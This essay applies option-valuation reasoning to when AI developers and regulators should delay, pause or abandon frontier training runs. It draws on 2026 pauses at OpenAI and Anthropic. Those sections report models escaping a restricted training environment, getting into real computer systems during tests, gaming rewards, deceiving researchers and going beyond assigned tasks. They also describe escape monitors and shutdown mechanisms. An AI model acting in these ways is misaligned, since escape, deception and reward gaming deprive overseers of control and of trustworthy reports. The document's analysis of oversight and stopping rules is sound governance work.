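In the tree that included the risk of catastrophe, with a 10 percent delay loss and the harm L at 100, waiting was worth 1.20 and starting now was worth −1.20. Suppose the chip reservation lapses after six months, so the developer must then start the run or give it up.

If x is the chance at that point that the run will lead to a catastrophe, the earlier formula makes starting worthwhile when

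x < (V − 9) / (V + L).

If demand has risen, V is 13.5 and the limit on x is 4.5 / 113.5, or about 4 percent. If V is only 11, the limit is 1.8 percent, because a run that will earn less has to be safer to be worth starting. If V is below 9, the run is not worth starting however safe it is.

| Part of the rule | In the example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The six-month date, or any earlier sign that the current model is more dangerous than assumed |
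| Threshold | V is above 9 and x is below (V − 9) / (V + L) |
| Decision-maker | One named executive who does not run the training team |
| Work during the wait | The safety research that should lower the risk from 2 to 1.2 percent |
| Start or give up | Start if the run meets the threshold; otherwise release the chips |

The developer can judge demand from prices and contracts, but somebody has to estimate x. The rule should state in advance how much each possible test result would change that estimate. Otherwise, the developer can decide what a result means after seeing it.

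The rule specifies the work to be done during the wait because waiting is worth only 0.83 if nobody does that work. It also sets a date for giving up, because a pause with no end date can continue without anyone deciding that it should.

### Reporting break-even values

It is more useful to report how much an input would have to change to reverse the choice than to report that waiting is worth 1.20, because the inputs can't support that much precision.

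In this example, waiting is better than starting now for any value of L. If L is above about 301, the developer should drop the run and retire its current model. With L at 100, it should do the same if the delay loss is above 29.5 percent per half-year. When the tree left out harm, a delay loss above 24 percent was a reason to start at once. If the tree includes enough harm that starting at once would be a losing choice, a high delay loss is instead a reason to drop the run.

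The same approach works at the six-month date. If demand has risen, the limits on the risk are:

| Harm L | Start only if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0% |
| 300 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.44% |
| 10,000 | 0.045% |

Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 0.5 percent and another puts it at 3 percent. Both would start the run if L were below about 137, and both would refuse if it were above about 887. They disagree about the decision only between those values, so they should find out whether L is in that range before arguing about the risk.

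Break-even values also show how much evidence would justify a pause. Suppose idle chips waste 0.1 a day. Stopping for one day to investigate an alarm is worthwhile if the stop has more than a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a harm of 100. A two-week stop costs 1.4, so the chance has to be above 1.4 percent.

Delaying the start of a run costs less than pausing it midway if other work can use the chips during the delay. A six-week delay then costs only the delay loss, about 0.24 on a model worth 10. A six-week pause mid-run, with the chips idle, would cost 4.2 more.

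### When people cannot agree on the risk

A regulator can't always check a developer's estimate of x. The developer has probably seen more evidence than the regulator, and may count less of the harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result for society, however the developer learns and however little of the harm it counts.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company scales up a technology irreversibly and learns both by scaling up and by waiting. The regulator first works out the maximum scale it would choose for each period if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. It makes this maximum a hard cap, charges the company nothing for staying under it, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit.

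In an invented example, a company can take up to two steps, now or in the next period. Each step yields 1 per period if the technology is safe and causes society a loss of 6 per period if it is unsafe. The chance that it is unsafe is 10 percent. Taking at least one step now is the only way to find out by the next period whether the technology is safe.

| Steps taken now | Expected value to society |
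|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| One | 1.5 |
| Two | 1.2 |

The best cap allows one step now and a second only if the technology proves safe. A company that counted only a third of the harm would prefer to take both steps at once, which the cap prevents.

If the company privately knows the technology is unsafe, it won't take even the first step, because it still bears some of the harm. The company's private knowledge therefore can't lower society's average result below 1.5. A company more eager than society slows down only for reasons that would make society slow down too.

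A tax or liability rule has no such guarantee, because its effect depends on what the company believes. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, recommends a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on experiments. Without the limit, even mild optimism can lead to results worse than any bound the regulator might set.

With this approach, the regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows, but it still needs a starting probability of danger and an estimate of the harm. In the small case, the one-step cap is right if that probability is between about 8 and 20 percent. Above 20 percent, the company should take no steps. People whose estimates fall on opposite sides of 20 percent will still disagree about the cap. They could adopt the strictest cap that anyone's estimate supports, but that would give the most pessimistic person a veto.

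### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed or stopped parts of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) attributes the company's first slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

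OpenAI used the option to shut down temporarily when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, much like the pilot in the staged example. Meanwhile, it strengthened the isolated environments in which models run code and expanded its monitoring. The largest run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

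A second pause followed within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces it to September 20, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and the automatic means of stopping it failed. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

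OpenAI then cut frontier training off from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company also used its strongest models to search for ways through the new barriers. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, dates the resumption to October 1. If the pause began on the day of the escape, it lasted 11 days. The same report says that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, announced about three weeks later that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Confidence was therefore a poor condition for resuming, since the company could meet it while weaknesses remained.

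Anthropic stopped less of its training but for longer. It paused training because of three incidents, disclosed on July 30, in which its models got into real computer systems during tests, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which models train, for several weeks, and built a monitor to catch escape attempts during that time. Most of the training had resumed by September 2, when Nolan (2026) compared the two companies' pauses in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitor, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

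The company had used smaller options earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, then restarted from an earlier checkpoint. In the running example, three days of a 90-day run would cost 0.3. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and readmitted each flagged one only after fixing it.

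OpenAI exercised its option to abandon the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it had built the model and spent most of the money. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Gangwar adds that it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

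The last case is the only one not prompted by an incident or a failed test. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is an example of the option to defer. Anthropic is using the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and the delay has not ended.

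A commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic would lose little from the delay, which would then be weak evidence of how much it is willing to give up for safety. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule to know.

Neither company appears to have published an option valuation of any of these choices. OpenAI executives wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A figure for that cost would show roughly how much harm OpenAI thought it was preventing. At the example's 0.1 a day, an 11-day pause costs 1.1, so with L at 100, it would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

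These cases show that developers can stop and restart training, but they are weaker evidence that developers will stop before something goes wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions.

### Safety frameworks as exercise rules

In finance, an exercise rule specifies when the owner of an option should use it. The clearest such rule in these companies' published safety practices covers a single alarm. If OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule has a trigger, a threshold, a deadline and people responsible for acting. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to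 continue, which makes sense when leaving chips idle for half an hour costs little compared with the possible harm.

The rule lacks a condition for restarting, and it depends on a working off switch. After the failure in September, OpenAI described a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's rules for larger decisions are less precise. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, and the chance of Astra reaching one of them contributed to the August slowdown. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, matches the company's practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union. It acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

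The legal framework covers events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A harm of $1 billion corresponds to an L of 1, and after a rise in demand, the developer in the example should start a run with that L unless the chance of harm is above 31 percent. A severity threshold helps identify risks to investigate, but deciding whether to stop also requires the probability of harm and the cost of stopping.

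OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, comes closer to a rule for a whole run. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a decision point after pretraining, when a developer can still save part of the budget. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its safeguards among research, internal use and public release, which are natural points to decide again whether to continue.

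Anthropic's most specific rules are also operational. Its monitor for tests blocks a suspected escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. After the April freeze, each repaired environment had to be recertified before it could be used in another run. When the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work.

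The published condition for halting altogether is much vaguer. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition has no observable trigger, and Amodei, who runs the company, would have to change his mind for it to be met.

The six-week delay has a clearer purpose, to reach a higher standard of alignment and security, but the announcement set a date for resuming rather than a test to pass first. A test set by the company would not satisfy everyone either, since Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

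### Choosing what to measure

In late November, OpenAI proposed a trigger that several developers could share. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to AI capability and to have safeguards ready before each step beyond them. The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

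The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's results as losses, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on internal code that OpenAI kept out of training. Models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

The advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, so they could often tell before committing the 9 whether a run would cross the limit.

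Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied with his company's figures and several objections. Each developer measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company doesn't mean the same thing at another. A shared test could solve this, but its text might end up in training data.

His more serious objection is that loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, so a limit on loss alone would not distinguish between them. It would also encourage developers to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path." According to Nolan, both companies had identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the summer's incidents.

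*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests. The proposal left open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass it. The alternatives to perplexity also have problems. A model may recognize that it is being tested for dangerous abilities, and a count of incidents rises only after something has gone wrong.

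A workable rule would probably use forecast loss to decide whether to start pretraining and a separate check before reinforcement learning. If the rule used several measures, the developer should have to satisfy all of them, because relying on whichever one passes would be like repeating a safety test until the model passes. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies to check results that developers would otherwise report themselves.

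### How rules fail in use

A rule for stopping a training run works only if the developer follows it. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that real options suit an organization only when it can specify in advance what would make it abandon a project. A share option expires on a fixed date and anyone can see whether it is worth exercising, but a project team can change its goal or look for another market, so it can always point to some version of the project that hasn't failed yet. Adner and Levinthal saw no easy solution, because strict criteria also end projects that might have found an unexpected use.

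Training runs are vulnerable to this problem. A model that disappoints at science may still look promising at coding, and another month of reinforcement learning might fix whatever is wrong. The two-step plan in the staged example is worth 3 if the developer always stops when the method fails, 2 if it carries on after half of the failures, and 1 if it always finishes.

Failing to act on a safety warning can be harder to notice. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false alarms, which left flawed ones in use for longer. In the earlier example of a safety test, a reviewer who suspects a false alarm will be right slightly more than half the time. But with L at 100, releasing a random quarter of the models that fail reduces the value of the test from 6.1 to 4.3.

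A developer can also follow the rule but change the threshold. Suppose that after six months, demand has risen and the assessors put the risk of the run at 4.5 percent, over the limit of 4 percent. Somebody then argues that L should have been 80 instead of 100. That change raises the limit to 4.8 percent, and the run goes ahead. The rule should therefore fix L before the results arrive and state who can change it.

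Some thresholds need to move as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit moves only in response to what the regulator learns. Assuming a finite number of technology levels, they prove that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Under other rules, a company may change its behavior to influence what the regulator does next, or the regulator may lose its reason to follow through.

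OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, just after deciding that Astra might have reached a critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it announced at the time added safeguards. But when a company rewrites a threshold as its model reaches it, outsiders can't easily tell whether evidence or convenience prompted the change. A rule that specified in advance what evidence would justify a change would make this easier to judge.

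People can also use the language of options to justify a decision they have already made. Tewari proves that if uncertainty about future AI progress grows while the average forecast stays the same, waiting and running a pilot both become at least as valuable as before, and the value of immediate deployment does not change. People can therefore cite uncertainty to support either a pause or an experiment, whichever they prefer.

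An analyst can get almost any answer from the deferral tree too, by raising the volatility to favor waiting or raising the delay loss to favor starting now. A determined advocate could defend either change. Break-even values are harder to manipulate because they show what a reader would have to believe to accept the decision. If nobody can name a result that would have changed the decision, the valuation probably didn't affect it.

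### A regulator's option to wait

Governments can use the same reasoning to justify delaying regulation. Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that regulators also have a real option, because they can act now or keep the power to act later, when they know more. A law passed too early may address the wrong problem. Rinehart answers the objection that the risks are too high to wait by arguing that regulators already have other tools, including consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He also argues that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention.

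The value of that option depends on whether the harm could come first. Suppose a rule would cost society 5 that nobody could recover, and would prevent a harm L if a suspected danger is real. The chance that it is real is 10 percent, and waiting a year would settle the matter. Let h be the chance that a real danger causes the harm within that year. Acting now costs 5, while waiting costs on average

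0.1 × [h × L + (1 − h) × 5].

Waiting is better if h is below 45 / (L − 5). With L at 100, the regulator should wait unless a real danger has more than a 47 percent chance of striking within the year. With L at 1,000, the limit is 4.5 percent, and with L at 10,000 it is 0.45 percent. Rinehart's argument is therefore strong for ordinary harms that regulators can observe and correct, and much weaker for a sudden catastrophe.

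Koh and Sanguanmoo describe the opposite option, in which holding back an irreversible technology now preserves the chance to halt it later if bad news arrives. A regulator that waits to pass a rule can still choose the rule later, but it may lose the ability to stop the technology.

A regulator gains nothing by waiting to stop a training run if it has no power to stop one, and most of the tools Rinehart lists apply after a product has reached the public. A law could grant the power now and leave the threshold for using it to be set as evidence arrives, which would preserve much of the flexibility Rinehart wants. Detecting a danger early would then be more useful, because somebody would have the authority to act on it. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.
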